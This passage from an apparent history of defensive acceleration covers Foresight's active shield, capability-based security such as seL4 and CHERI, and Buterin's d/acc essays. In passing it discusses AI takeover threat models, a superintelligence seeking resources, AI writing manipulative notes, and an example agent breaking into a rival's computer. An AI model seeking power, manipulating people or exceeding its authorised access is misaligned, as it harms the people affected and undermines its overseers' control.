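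- Top-down surveillance, in which an authority watches everyone. They thought it tends to lead to abuse.
- Mutual surveillance, in which the public also watches the authorities, as David Brin proposed in *The Transparent Society* (1998). This can hold abuse in check, but it destroys privacy.
- Automatic monitoring, in which a decentralised network of software analyses the data and reveals nothing to people unless it detects something on a list agreed in advance. The authors called each such trigger a tripwire.

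They preferred automatic monitoring, although they expected it to be difficult to build. Their precedent was ThinThread, which William Binney started while a senior official at the US National Security Agency. It kept personal data encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to link the person to a serious crime. The agency cancelled it just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and later adopted a similar system without those protections. The example is encouraging about the technology, but much less so about whether institutions will choose to protect privacy.

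The same three authors returned to the subject in the Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future*. Its chapter *Defend Against Physical Threats* borrows a comparison with a bomb-sniffing dog, which reacts to explosives and reveals nothing else about a suitcase's contents. Some face-recognition systems already work similarly, searching encrypted images and reporting only whether a suspect appears. A zero-knowledge proof might also let a monitor show that it had kept to the agreed tripwires.

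The book acknowledges a problem with having the monitors check one another. They can see when one of them attacks somebody, but not when it quietly leaks private data, and outsiders cannot simply inspect the monitor because the data inside is supposed to stay private. The authors hoped that progress in cryptography would help, but they had no complete solution.

They also proposed a measure that governments could adopt much sooner, putting a recorder in every automated machine able to kill people and publishing the footage after a delay. They would accept a delay of twenty years at first and try to negotiate a shorter one later.

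### The monopoly of force

In the 2017 version of the active shield, the network's members watch each other and everyone else, and take immediate physical action against any member that malfunctions. Peterson and colleagues say the complete system would "create and maintain an effective monopoly of force". People normally use that phrase about a state, so it is an odd goal for a paper that opposes centralised solutions.

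The shield would be decentralised in that its design would be public, many parties would switch it on together, and no single member could command the others. But everybody would live under the same rules, with no way to opt out, and a bad rule would apply everywhere at once. The paper does not explain how people would change the rules or who would decide that a member had malfunctioned. If a majority of the members decided, anyone who gained control of a majority would have the power that Drexler gave his leading force. An attacker might be able to take over many members at once, because members running the same software could share the same flaw.

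So the design keeps a central power but spreads its operation among the members. This is still better than giving the power to one government, provided the members stay independent permanently.

Deploying the shield could also start the war it is meant to prevent. Once the designs exist, whichever side builds its part first could attack before the others are ready. Even if nobody wants a war, each side has a reason to strike first because it fears another will. The authors call this a Hobbesian trap and admit they see no simple way out. Design-ahead makes the trap worse because every side can see what is coming and has time to plan for it.

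In the book, the Foresight Institute's authors add that the United States and China would have to give up a good deal of military power, and that a state able to deploy a shield with safeguards could also deploy one without them. Their "great fear" is that an active shield would itself be a permanent military takeover. They would still try to build one, because they expect automated surveillance and enforcement to arrive anyway, without internal controls. The case for a shield therefore depends on that forecast. If people can still prevent automated enforcement from spreading, building a shield might bring about the takeover the authors fear. They also suggest defence pacts, trade and contacts between scientists, none of which requires a shield, as ways to keep power spread out.

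### A program with access to one file

The proposals for securing computers are more convincing. Nobody can build a physical wall that withstands every possible force, but *Uphold Voluntarism: Digital Defense*, a chapter in the updated edition of *Gaming the Future*, argues that software is different because perfect boundaries between programs are easy to make. This is a possible answer to Omohundro's worry that a clever system would treat any barrier as a problem to solve, because a perfect barrier would have no weakness for the system to exploit.

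Peterson and colleagues argue that most of the techniques needed have existed since the 1960s and 1970s. The main one is capability-based security, which Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described in 1966. When someone uses a spelling checker on a letter, an ordinary computer runs the checker with all of that person's permissions. The checker can read the letter, but it can also read the person's bank statements and delete their family photographs. This is because the computer keeps a list of which users may open each file, and it treats the checker as the user.

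On a capability system, the checker starts with no access to anything. When the user picks the letter, the system gives the checker a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies the letter and carries permission to use it. The checker can pass this reference to a helper, such as a dictionary, but it cannot request any other file. A malicious checker could ruin only that letter, and it could not send the letter to anyone because nobody gave it a network connection.

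Giving a program only the access it needs for its job is called the principle of least authority. It protects equally well against a programmer's mistake, a criminal and a hostile AI, so it fully qualifies as hardening.

If 20 programs can each damage all of someone's 1,000 files, there are 20,000 ways for a program to damage a file. Giving each program only the five files it needs reduces that to 100. The digital-defence chapter recommends doing the same at every level, down to the parts inside each program. In the chapter's example, each level removes one ninth of the remaining risk, so (8/9)ⁿ is left after n levels, or about 31 per cent after ten. The chapter stresses that the numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows how to measure the real quantities. The reduction stops wherever someone runs an old program in a sealed box, because the program can still damage anything inside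 the box.

To trust the boundaries, people must also trust the software that maintains them. Peterson and colleagues' best example is seL4, the small core of an operating system, which uses capabilities and has a computer-checked proof of its security. A team of professional attackers made no progress against it. Peterson and colleagues conclude that software secured this way would withstand an AGI, because the proof does not depend on how intelligent the attacker is.

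Like the proofs Omohundro wanted, this one holds only if the real machine matches the model. A manufacturer might have built in a hidden way to take control, perhaps on a government's secret orders. The paper suggests using reprogrammable chips, each with a different random layout, so that no single hidden change could subvert most of them. It estimates that this would reduce performance at least tenfold compared with ordinary chips.

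### Earthquake codes and genetic takeover

The techniques are old, but hardly anyone uses them. Peterson and colleagues blame the cost of replacing a software industry worth trillions of dollars. They report a rule of thumb that a security mechanism costing even 3 per cent more is very unlikely to spread widely.

Small companies also have little reason to pay for better security. Attackers prefer bigger targets, so a new company does better to spend its money on the product and follow the usual security advice. Once it is big enough to attract them, it can afford to manage its weaknesses without fixing them. According to the paper, even a major breach would be unlikely to change this. Frightened managers would put more money into the standard methods that had just failed, because the alternatives would look experimental.

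Their solution is genetic takeover, a term from a theory about the origin of life. A new system grows inside the old one, works alongside it and eventually replaces it. Personal computers did this to mainframes, which had once seemed permanent. Similarly, seL4 can run all of Linux, a conventional operating system, isolated from the rest of the system, so people can keep their old programs while they move to safer ones.

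The paper compares this to earthquake safety. Building codes require owners to reinforce unsafe buildings when they renovate them, so a city becomes safer over the years without demolishing them all at once. The comparison is a good one, but owners pay for the reinforcement because the government can refuse permission for the work if they don't. A takeover with no such authority has to offer buyers something they already want.

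Moving to secure systems also takes time. In 2017 the authors expected software that finds and exploits new flaws by itself to arrive before AGI, and they did not think existing systems would survive it. They later described ransomware as the best people could hope for, because it harms the owners of weak systems one at a time while the rest of the world keeps working. But this helps only if victims can buy something more secure afterwards.

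### seL4, Capsicum and CHERI in 2026

In 2017, none of the secure systems named in the paper were widely used in industry. The best recent figures are for CHERI, which builds capabilities into the processor. Each memory reference carries limits on what a program can access with it, and the chip blocks any access beyond them. This prevents many of the memory errors common in C programs.

Governments and industry have invested about $300 million in CHERI over some 15 years, according to the CHERI Alliance's *CHERI basics* (2025). The chip designer Arm produced Morello desktop machines for companies and universities to evaluate, and commercial products have followed, the CHERI Research Centre at Cambridge reports. The first chips of ICENI, a small CHERI design, were on their way back from the factory in November 2025, with mass production planned for 2026, according to the CHERIoT Platform's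 *CHERIoT 1.0* (2025). But the CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) found that most adoption still consisted of evaluation, prototypes and early pilots.

The extra hardware CHERI needs is one barrier to its adoption. *CHERI Mocha* (Orensanz Martinez, 2026) reports that adding CHERI protection to Ibex, a small processor core, makes the core 57 per cent larger. However, an older and weaker form of memory protection already makes it 42 per cent larger, so for a designer who would have included that anyway, CHERI makes the core only about 11 per cent larger. The core is also just one part of a chip, and its area is not a measure of its speed or price. On these figures, the extra area looks acceptable for devices where security matters, though probably not yet for everything else.

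The other two systems are harder to assess, because they are free software and nobody has to report using them. Capsicum, which adds capabilities to Unix, is part of the FreeBSD operating system but protects only programs whose developers choose to use it. *SoK: Capability Operating Systems* (2026) describes a recent resurgence of interest in capability systems after six decades of work, and finds that researchers still disagree about what capabilities are for. Nine years after the Foresight paper, its authors' pessimism about adoption has held up well. AI agents capable of breaking into real companies arrived before most of the replacement was past the pilot stage.

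### Ethereum as a test

Peterson and colleagues placed more hope in blockchains. Anyone who finds a flaw in a cryptocurrency can steal money, and the victims usually cannot get it back, so weak systems fail early and in public. The authors thought the systems that survived might be the start of a software ecosystem that could withstand attacks that would destroy ordinary programs.

Their main example was Buterin's Ethereum, which they described as a computer that people can trust because many participants repeat its calculations. By their estimate, this repetition makes it at least 10,000 times slower than the randomised chips, and so at least 100,000 times slower than ordinary ones. It can keep track of payments and contracts, but it is too slow to run a hospital.

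Secure foundations did not protect everything built on them either. In 2016 a hacker used a known bug in the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, to take about $60 million. Ethereum's users then adopted a new version of the software that reversed the theft. Peterson and colleagues called this a terrible precedent, because it let people override the system's rules after the event. The episode also bears on their own plan for an active shield, because a decentralised network set aside its rules when enough of its members agreed, and those members controlled only money.

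The 2017 paper cites both Omohundro and Buterin, whose blog post was its source for the episode. Introducing the updated edition of *Gaming the Future*, Duettmann (2024) wrote that the book explores many themes of the emerging d/acc community and pointed readers to Buterin's essay. These references show that the Foresight authors knew the work of both men, but they are not evidence that Buterin took the idea from Foresight.

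## Buterin's 2023 essay on defensive acceleration

On 27 November 2023 Buterin posted *My techno-optimism*, the 10,000-word essay that gave defensive acceleration its name. Buterin (2023) agreed with technology enthusiasts that most new technology makes life better, and with people worried about AI that it might be an exception.

### Andreessen, e/acc and the OpenAI board

A month earlier, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published a "techno-optimist manifesto", which called for faster progress driven by markets and condemned the fear of new technology as an ideology of stagnation. Supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, had been making a similar case online. The movement's best-known writer, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted as Beff Jezos. On 17 November, the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, with almost no explanation. Most of the staff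 threatened to leave, and Altman returned within a week.

Fortune (2023) described the essay as a response to Andreessen, while the crypto news outlet Unchained called it a specific response to the rift at OpenAI. Buterin addressed both, arguing with Andreessen's manifesto and citing OpenAI's board as an example of a few people holding a great deal of power. He and Verdon have continued the argument since. In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a podcast episode from Andreessen's firm, they debated whether anyone can or should steer AI progress.

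### From costly delay to building defences

Buterin starts with the harm that delay causes. Life expectancy rose so much over the past century, in poor countries as well as rich ones, that the two world wars show up only as dips on the chart. If medicine raises it as much in the coming decades, delaying that progress by even ten years would lead to a great many deaths. He thinks the US drug regulator is far too cautious, and complains that people treat 20 deaths in a failed experiment as a tragedy and 200,000 deaths from a delayed treatment as a statistic.

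Buterin disagrees with Andreessen about what caused the improvement, arguing that the pursuit of profit alone would not have produced it. City air is much cleaner than during London's Great Smog of 1952 because people decided to clean it. Solar panels became cheap after decades of concern about the climate had led governments and companies to pay for the research. He writes that version N of a civilisation's technology often causes a problem and version N+1 fixes it, but only if people make the effort.

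The physicist Michael Nielsen published a commentary, *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, two days later. Nielsen (2023) shares Buterin's unease about slowing technology down, but adds that people have also made progress by giving up dangerous products, including very profitable ones, such as asbestos and the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer. Buterin also cites the ozone layer as a success, and it recovered because a treaty restricted the old chemicals while manufacturers developed new ones, so his examples of success include some restrictions.

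Buterin next argues that AI differs in kind from the printing press or the telephone, whose critics turned out to be wrong. He calls it a new type of mind that may surpass ours, as humans surpassed monkeys. A nuclear war or an engineered plague would probably leave survivors somewhere, but a hostile superintelligence might leave none. His main reason for worry is instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with many different goals would all seek resources and safety. The Earth has plenty of resources, and its people are a predictable threat to an AI's safety.

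Buterin calls all this speculative, but thinks it has survived more than a decade of scrutiny and deserves at least a little worry. Thorstad and Gallow have weakened that claim, but Buterin's programme doesn't depend on it, because he is just as worried about what people would do with AI.

Rulers of large empires could not watch everybody, so distant places kept some freedom, as in the Chinese proverb that the sky is high and the emperor is far away. Cameras can now collect the information needed to watch people, and AI can interpret it. Buterin noted that OpenAI served more than 100 million customers with 500 employees, and feared that a political elite of 500 could control a whole country by similar means. Rulers have also needed soldiers, who sometimes refuse to fire, and an army of robots would remove that limit on their power.

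Buterin distrusts plans to protect the world by giving a small group extreme power and hoping the group uses it well. His example is OpenAI's board, which made a huge decision in secret and would not explain it. The example is odd because the board lost as soon as the employees objected, but its defeat supports his wider argument. If the board could have run the company with AI, it would not have needed the employees and could have ignored their threat to leave.

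### Switzerland, Zomia and the steppe

Buterin draws on geography to explain why he expects defence to protect freedom as well as lives. In Switzerland, the cantons hold much of the power, voters settle major questions by referendum, and according to Buterin many people don't know who the president is. He attributes much of this to the mountains. He also cites Zomia, the highlands of South-East Asia, where whole peoples lived outside any state for centuries, as the political scientist James C. Scott described in *The Art of Not Being Governed*. He contrasts these places with the Eurasian steppe, where nothing stops an army on horseback.

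In a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that people on the steppe had to conquer or be conquered, whereas people behind mountains or water were safe enough to be open-minded and to trade. This is plausible because a community that is hard to invade needs a smaller army and a less powerful ruler to command it, and can stay independent without joining an empire for protection.

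Counterexamples are easy to find. Mountains helped Afghans outlast British, Soviet and American armies, and the Taliban now govern there. North Korea, a dictatorship, is mostly mountainous. Foreign armies left the islands of Japan alone for more than two centuries under the Tokugawa shoguns, who restricted where people could live and travel. The French invaded Switzerland in 1798 despite the Alps. The sea protected Britain, which was fairly free at home, but its navy used that safety to build an empire abroad.

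The Dutch Republic is an exception to Buterin's account because it was among the freest states in Europe despite being almost completely flat. It defended itself by flooding its own fields in front of invaders. This supports the part of his argument that matters most to him, that people can build a defence where nature did not supply one.

The cases suggest that easy defence protects whoever is already in charge. Mountains tend to keep free communities free, but they also make warlords very hard to remove. Buterin partly acknowledges this when he discusses the proverb, noting that the emperor's absence can leave room for local strongmen to rob and oppress people.

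By January 2025 he had narrowed the claim. In *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?*, the Chinese translation of a follow-up essay, Buterin (2025) says he wants the kind of defence found in Switzerland or Zomia, not that of feudal lords in castles. Castles favour defence about as strongly as any technology can, but lords used them to control the peasants around them. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) restates the goal as "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom. The geographical premise works only if the people whom a defence protects also control it.

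### Who is the attacker?

Buterin divides defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits. In the world of atoms, large-scale defence protects against missiles and broken supply chains, while small-scale defence protects against disease and, later, nanotechnology.

Buterin divides defence in the world of bits into two kinds, based on how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. If somebody steals your bank password and empties your account, all reasonable people will agree that the thief is the attacker, and protection against this is cyber defence. If somebody posts that a medicine is dangerous, he may sincerely believe that he is protecting people and that the company selling it is the attacker. Buterin calls protection in such cases info defence. A computer can check a password on its own, but deciding whether a post is misleading takes the judgement of a large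 group of people.

Some cases fall in between. A crypto wallet that warns its owner about a likely scam relies on a judgement, though a less controversial one than a judgement about politics.

### Starlink and the village solar panel

Buterin thinks the most underrated physical defence is infrastructure that keeps working when supplies stop. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains rather than from the blast and radiation, so he wants people to be able to live comfortably without goods from the other side of the world. He also counts settlements on other planets as physical defence, because the skills needed to be self-sufficient there would be useful on Earth.

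Buterin's working example is Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which had kept much of Ukraine online since the Russian invasion. An army can cut off a town by destroying its cables and phone masts. A Starlink dish connects to whichever satellite is overhead, so the attacker has to find each dish or disable thousands of satellites. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he asked for an equivalent of Starlink for electricity, perhaps independent solar power for every home and village, and for similar ways to produce food and vaccines.

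Starlink withstands bombs well, but a single company owns it and a software bug can stop it. In 2022 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused a Ukrainian request to extend the service to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. On 24 July 2025 a failure in SpaceX's software took the network down around the world for about two and a half hours, including at the Ukrainian front. Elsewhere in the essay, Buterin warns about companies that control a choke point and use it to exclude people, and Starlink fits that description. A solar panel on a village roof is a much better example of what he wants.

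### Balvi and the air indoors

Buterin's most detailed example is biological. In 2021 a large windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a cryptocurrency, paid for two organisations, CryptoRelief and Balvi. CryptoRelief worked on the Covid emergency in India and then on medical research there. Balvi funds ambitious projects against Covid and other airborne diseases, and insists that the results be open source. The defences Buterin lists are ultraviolet light that disinfects air, filters, cheap tests, masks, vaccines, and software that looks for early signs of an epidemic in public data. He compares this to the work of nineteenth-century engineers who defeated cholera by cleaning the water.

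Clean air is appealing because it could end an outbreak without anyone having to identify the virus first or order people to stay at home. If each infected person infects 1.8 others, one case leads to about 357 new cases in the tenth round of infection (1.8¹⁰ ≈ 357). If better air halves the number each person infects to 0.9, each round is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out.

On 80,000 Hours, Buterin imagined a worst case in which somebody releases a plague that kills 45 per cent of the people it infects and spreads from each of them to 18 others. Defenders would have to prevent more than 94 per cent of those infections to get the number below one, and cleaner air alone would not achieve that. Even if transmission were halved, each person would still infect nine others. He therefore added early detection, followed by open-source vaccines that people anywhere could manufacture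 and take as a nasal spray. He wanted all of this to happen within a month of the outbreak and hoped it would make lockdowns and vaccine mandates unnecessary.

In January 2025 Buterin reported progress on open-source vaccines and growing recognition of the value of clean indoor air. This is a supporter's own account, and growing recognition doesn't show that indoor air has become cleaner. In the 2024 interview he had been more pessimistic, complaining that the vaccine programmes had stalled and that almost nobody was trying to put filters in every room, although the whole job might cost the government at most $5 billion.

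Nielsen argues that markets supply too little safety because it is often a public good, which people benefit from whether or not they pay for it. A restaurant that filters its air bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to people its customers would have infected later. Nielsen adds that the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times the profit. He complains that Buterin never specifies how the market should change. Buterin in effect replies that d/acc gives developers profitable things to build, but Balvi, his best example, depended on a windfall.

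### A passport proof

Buterin cited cryptocurrency as evidence that cyber defence can work. Anyone able to break into the right wallets could have anonymously stolen hundreds of billions of dollars, yet most of the money had stayed put for more than a decade. He also welcomed the move from installed programs to web browsers, since a program in a browser can't read arbitrary files on the computer. This restriction is a small step towards the least authority that Peterson and colleagues recommended.

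Buterin is most enthusiastic about zero-knowledge proofs. Suppose a website runs an online poll in which each citizen of a country may vote once. If it collected copies of everyone's passports, its operators would know how each person voted, and a hacker might steal the data. A modern passport contains a chip with the holder's details and a digital signature from the government. The holder's phone can prove that it has validly signed details from the right country without revealing the details themselves.

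To prevent double voting, the phone also computes a code from the passport and the name of the poll. A passport always gives the same code for the same poll, so the website rejects a second vote. It gives a different code for a different poll, so the two polls' websites can't link the votes to the same person.

Buterin's proof removes a great deal of surveillance and decentralises the checking, but the government still decides who gets a passport and could issue a thousand false ones to itself. In a simple version of the design, it could also compute the codes from its own records and find out who voted. Buterin's essay also describes Zupass, a ticket and voting application that thousands of people had used at an Ethereum event, where the organisers issued the credentials. In January 2025 Buterin reported that governments' identity systems and social media were using proofs of this kind.

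### Community Notes

Buterin's example of info defence is Community Notes, which lets users of X, formerly Twitter, attach corrections to posts. He likes it because it ranks notes that win approval across the political spectrum above notes that are simply popular.

Suppose someone posts that a new law bans gas cookers. One user writes Note A, which calls the post a lie from the oil lobby. Another writes Note B, which points out that the law applies only to new buildings and links to its text. A hundred people rate both notes, and 70 of them lean left.

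| | Approval among 70 left-leaning raters | Approval among 30 right-leaning raters | Total | Average of the two approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 65 | 3 | 68 | 51% |
| Note B | 42 | 20 | 62 | 63% |

Note A would win a simple vote, but Note B does better once each camp counts equally. The actual system isn't given anybody's politics. It estimates where people stand from the ratings they have made, using the formula

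rating ≈ μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The average of all ratings is μ, and iᵤ is how generous this user is. The term fᵤ is the user's position on the main line of disagreement, and fₙ is how far the note leans to one side. If left-leaning people like a note because it leans left, the last term accounts for their approval. The note's own helpfulness is iₙ, and X displays the note only if iₙ is high enough. If one camp is at +1, the other is at −1 and everyone is equally generous, μ + iₙ equals the average in the last column.

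Under this method, a true note on the most divisive subjects may never appear because too few people in one camp or the other support it. Both camps will also readily approve a note that contains a mistake they share. X owns the system and could switch it off, although it publishes the code and the ratings so that outsiders can check the results.

In January 2025 Buterin reported that Community Notes was still doing very well. That month Meta announced that it would replace its fact-checkers in the United States with a similar system. This is good evidence that companies find the idea attractive, though Meta may have wanted to save money and avoid political trouble.

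An early objection to the essay, that attackers may improve faster than defenders, applies most strongly here. Someone training an AI to manipulate people can measure success directly, by whether those people clicked, paid or voted. It is much harder to measure whether an AI has helped people think well. Buterin's method of bridging the two camps does not solve this problem, because a capable AI could learn to write misleading notes that please both.

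### The nine polls

Buterin supported his distrust of small groups with polls from that November. He asked people whether, if a technology was too dangerous for everyone to use, they would rather let one body monopolise it with a ten-year head start or delay it by ten years for everyone. He ran the question on three platforms, with a company, a government and a multinational body as the possible monopolist. Buterin reports that delay won in all nine cases, by at least two to one in seven.

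Buterin acknowledges that each poll was small, but argues that the uniform result across different platforms makes up for it. Repeating the poll nine times reduces the role of chance, but doesn't correct for the bias of asking the same sort of people. As Nielsen points out, Buterin's followers tend to be interested in alternatives to state-run currency, so one would expect them to oppose a central authority. The question also assumed that somebody would restrict the technology, so the results can't show how many people wanted any restriction on AI.

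Buterin suggested that governments might ban extremely advanced AI research, perhaps with an exception for medicine, and require the makers of permitted models to release them as open source. He thought this might be more popular than licensing a few companies, because nobody would get a monopoly.

But the respondents chose between outcomes without having to say who would enforce them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin said that a real pause would probably need something like a global government, and that people would try to take control of it for other purposes. Many who voted for delay might have voted differently if the question had mentioned the inspectors needed to enforce it.

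### One authority, many rivals or a merger

After describing his defences, Buterin admits that he has not yet dealt with superintelligent AI. His filters and passport proofs mainly protect against viruses, criminals and governments, whereas Omohundro wanted to harden infrastructure because he expected powerful AI systems to attack it.

Buterin considers two plans others had proposed. Under the first, a single international consortium would build superintelligence for everyone. He thinks the consortium would probably become a minimal world government if it succeeded, and his polls had persuaded him that people trust nobody with that job.

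The alternative is to have many AIs of similar strength, so that none can dominate. Peterson and colleagues had recommended this, but Buterin, the founder of the decentralised network Ethereum, thinks it would be unstable. Ethereum runs on several independently written programs so that a bug in one should not bring down the network, yet one of them, Prysm, came to run more than 70 per cent of it. Its share fell below 45 per cent only after people in the community pushed for a change. With superintelligent AIs, the strongest might improve itself and pull ahead very quickly, leaving nobody strong enough to push back. Nielsen agrees, because information businesses often end up dominated by one or two companies.

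Even a stable balance would not satisfy Buterin. He had asked people which fictional future with superintelligence they would like to live in, and by far the most common answer was Iain Banks's *Culture* novels. Life there is long and comfortable, but machines called Minds make all the important decisions, and Buterin thinks the humans are little more than pets. The arrangement in *Star Trek*, where people give the orders, seems to him impossible to sustain. He compares a superintelligence under human control to an adult who is the legal slave of an eight-year-old child, since most adults could probably talk the child into signing a paper that set them free.

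Nielsen replies that chess computers have been far stronger than people for years and have not taken over the world championship. This is a fair warning against assuming that the more capable side always takes control, but the comparison is limited because a chess program has no aims beyond the game and the organisers don't allow it to enter.

Buterin hopes that people will merge with AI. He would begin with tools that keep a person involved throughout, such as a drawing program in which the artist and the AI take turns improving a picture. Brain-computer interfaces would come next and cut the delay in communication between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Later steps might include improving the brain biologically and finally uploading, or running a person's mind on a computer. He calls uploading the ultimate d/acc for physical security, because people could protect themselves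 by keeping backups.

Buterin recognises that the path is irreversible and that powerful people might get there first, so he wants an open-source movement to lead it. In *权力集中与技术滥用*, a Chinese translation of an essay from August 2025, Buterin (2025) raises the same fear about life extension and genetic enhancement and again turns to open source. Nielsen doubts that this is enough. Anyone may modify the open-source browser he uses, but hardly anyone has the skill and time, so in practice he uses what its makers give him. A person whose memory ran on such software would depend on its makers far more.

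A larger problem for the merger is Buterin's own argument against *Star Trek*, that civilisations in which humans take a back seat will outcompete those that insist on human control. If so, a machine that doesn't wait for a human brain should also outcompete one that does, even when the wait is only a few milliseconds. He partly answers this by saying that human feedback at every step would make the system safer, but safety helps in a competition only if customers, or somebody with authority, reward it.

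### Dual use and failures that come once

Many technologies can both protect and harm. Buterin calls nuclear weapons offensive and nuclear power neutral, but he expects some technologies to be hard to classify. He compares this to arguments over what counts as freedom, which have not made people give up on freedom. Nielsen thinks classification is harder than Buterin suggests. Countries with nuclear weapons often describe them as defensive, and a group could let its enemies die by withholding a vaccine, which does not make the vaccine a weapon. Nielsen finds it clearer to ask whose interest a technology serves, though people can deceive themselves about that too.

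The best reply is that d/acc needs only a rough ranking of technologies by how defensive they are. Air filters would be very hard to use to attack a city. A missile shield is less clearly defensive, because a country that no longer fears retaliation may be more willing to attack. Buterin is wary of military technology for a related reason. He told 80,000 Hours that an engineer might start work because of the war in Ukraine and a year later see the results used in a different war, such as the one in Gaza. The ranking works least well for information technology, because a government could use a tool that labels falsehoods against its critics.

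Other early critics objected to Buterin's optimism that version N+1 of a technology fixes the problems caused by version N. Smog, acid rain and the damaged ozone layer did harm for years while people worked out what to do. If the first serious failure of an AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to build the next version. Buterin himself had said that a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors, so his historical examples offer no reassurance about that danger.

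They matter less to Buterin's programme than to his outlook, however, because defences such as clean air would be in place before the attack. But the people building these defences have to foresee roughly what the attack will be. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) opens with a case in which experts failed to predict how their own device would behave. In Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, the designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that most of the lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

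Nielsen's main reservation about d/acc in 2023 concerned "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilisation and would be trivial to make if anyone knew how. Only ignorance protects people from them today. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist, but otherwise calls it a good start that does not address how to avoid discovering them. More open research could make discovery more likely. Buterin moved some way towards restriction in 2025 by adding legal liability and the option of a soft pause, but neither would stop somebody from stumbling on a recipe outside AI. In 2023 he had left open whether any defence could hold against a superintelligence.

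### Whom Buterin cites and thanks

Buterin says that his core idea has roots in differential technology development, and he recommends the 2022 paper by Sandbrink and colleagues. He tells effective altruists that d/acc is a re-branding of differential technology development with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. The essay does not name Omohundro, Drexler or the Foresight Institute. The links in its opening pages lead to Andreessen's manifesto, replies by other writers, and statistics on health and poverty.

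That debt also links Buterin indirectly to Drexler. When Bostrom described differential technological development in 2002, one of his examples was nanotechnology, where he wanted defence systems in place before many powers had offensive ones. Drexler had addressed the same problem in 1986 with design-ahead and active shields. So Buterin could have picked up the concern with timing without reading Drexler.

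Buterin explains why AI is dangerous using instrumental convergence, which is Bostrom's name for an argument Omohundro made. The two steps Buterin describes, consuming resources and ensuring safety, are two of Omohundro's basic AI drives. But nothing in the essay resembles Omohundro's plan for verified infrastructure. Buterin illustrates his ideas on computer security with examples from wallets, browsers and Ethereum, which he knew from his own work.

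The people Buterin thanks for feedback include Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had written the mathematical model of Omohundro's claim about resources with Benson-Tilsen, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk. Both men knew the earlier literature well, but Buterin does not record what their comments on the draft changed.

The most direct link to Foresight's circle is in the passage on keeping people involved in AI decisions. Buterin recommends the Open Agency Architecture, which splits an AI into separate parts for planning, acting and interpreting information, with human feedback between them. The researcher David Dalrymple had published a design under that name in December 2022, and Drexler described a very similar one, the open agency model, two months later. Both designs are ways to build AI safely and have little to do with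 hardening. The essay shows no sign that Buterin took any of his ideas about hardening directly from Omohundro or Foresight, and his disagreement with Foresight over rival AIs makes it more likely that he came to them separately.

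## The 2025 revision: legal liability and a pause on computing hardware

Air filters, secure software and open-source vaccines take years to build, and powerful AI may arrive before they are ready. In *d/acc: one year later*, posted on 5 January 2025, Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his 2023 essay. People working on AI safety had made the argument, and they thought his programme would suit a world with fifty years to prepare. If AGI was three years away and superintelligence three years after that, people would also have to slow the dangerous technology down.

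Buterin admitted that his first essay had made only vague appeals against building risky kinds of superintelligence. He now considered which laws he would support if the danger was high and superintelligence was perhaps five years away. He favored legal liability, and would support a soft pause on large-scale computing hardware if he became convinced that liability was too weak.

### The d/acc day at Devcon

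By then d/acc had a small movement behind it. In November 2024 supporters held a one-day summit at Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference, with speakers on each of Buterin's four kinds of defence and on neurotechnology. Buterin gave a ten-minute talk, *The d/acc Vision* (2024), and joined the economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado for the *d/acc closing panel* (2024). He was pleased that people from distant fields seemed to enjoy hearing about each other's work. But he is an enthusiast, and a good conference doesn't show that anyone built more defences afterwards.

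People were already stretching the d/acc label. Buterin noted that some who used it described their focus as "OFFENSE". He had earlier argued that delay does harm, and he now added that whoever cheats most on a slowdown gets ahead. He granted that restraint had worked so far with nuclear weapons, but thought it could not work forever. Both of his objections to slowing down also apply to the soft pause he proposed.

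### Rules that go out of date

Buterin's first worry about regulation was that legislators design it around current technology. California's SB-1047, the main AI bill of 2024, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and made developers liable if they took too little care. Buterin disagreed with critics who called it a threat to open source, because even Meta's Llama 3 probably fell below the threshold. But he thought the threshold was already becoming outdated, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained an excellent model for about $6 million, and newer models such as OpenAI's o1 did more of their computing after training, when producing an answer.

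He also thought that if a superintelligence caused a disaster, the people responsible would most likely be in the armed forces, which governments tend to exempt from safety laws. He therefore looked for rules that don't depend on a particular technology, and for a pause that armies couldn't evade.

### Users, deployers and developers

Liability lets people who suffer harm sue for compensation, without anyone having to predict how AI will work or decide in advance who may use it. US law already offers several grounds for suing, though deciding whom to sue is harder. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) lists four grounds, including negligence, which requires reasonable care against foreseeable injuries, and strict liability for unusual activities that remain very risky even when people take care.

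Buterin prefers to place liability on users first, because they decide what the AI does. Suppose a shopkeeper tells an AI agent to find out a rival's prices, and it breaks into the rival's computer. If the shopkeeper has to pay for the damage, he will want an agent that checks with him before doing anything drastic. Buterin hopes this would steer developers towards "mecha suits for the human mind" and away from AI that acts on its own. He adds that user liability gives companies less reason to spy on customers or block access from whole regions.

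But many users could never pay for a catastrophe, and some are anonymous. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI developer has money and would demand a product that was unlikely to get them sued. This argument works better for companies buying AI than for the public. As *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* points out, some people will misuse any widely available product, however much they stand to lose, so the product has to withstand misuse.

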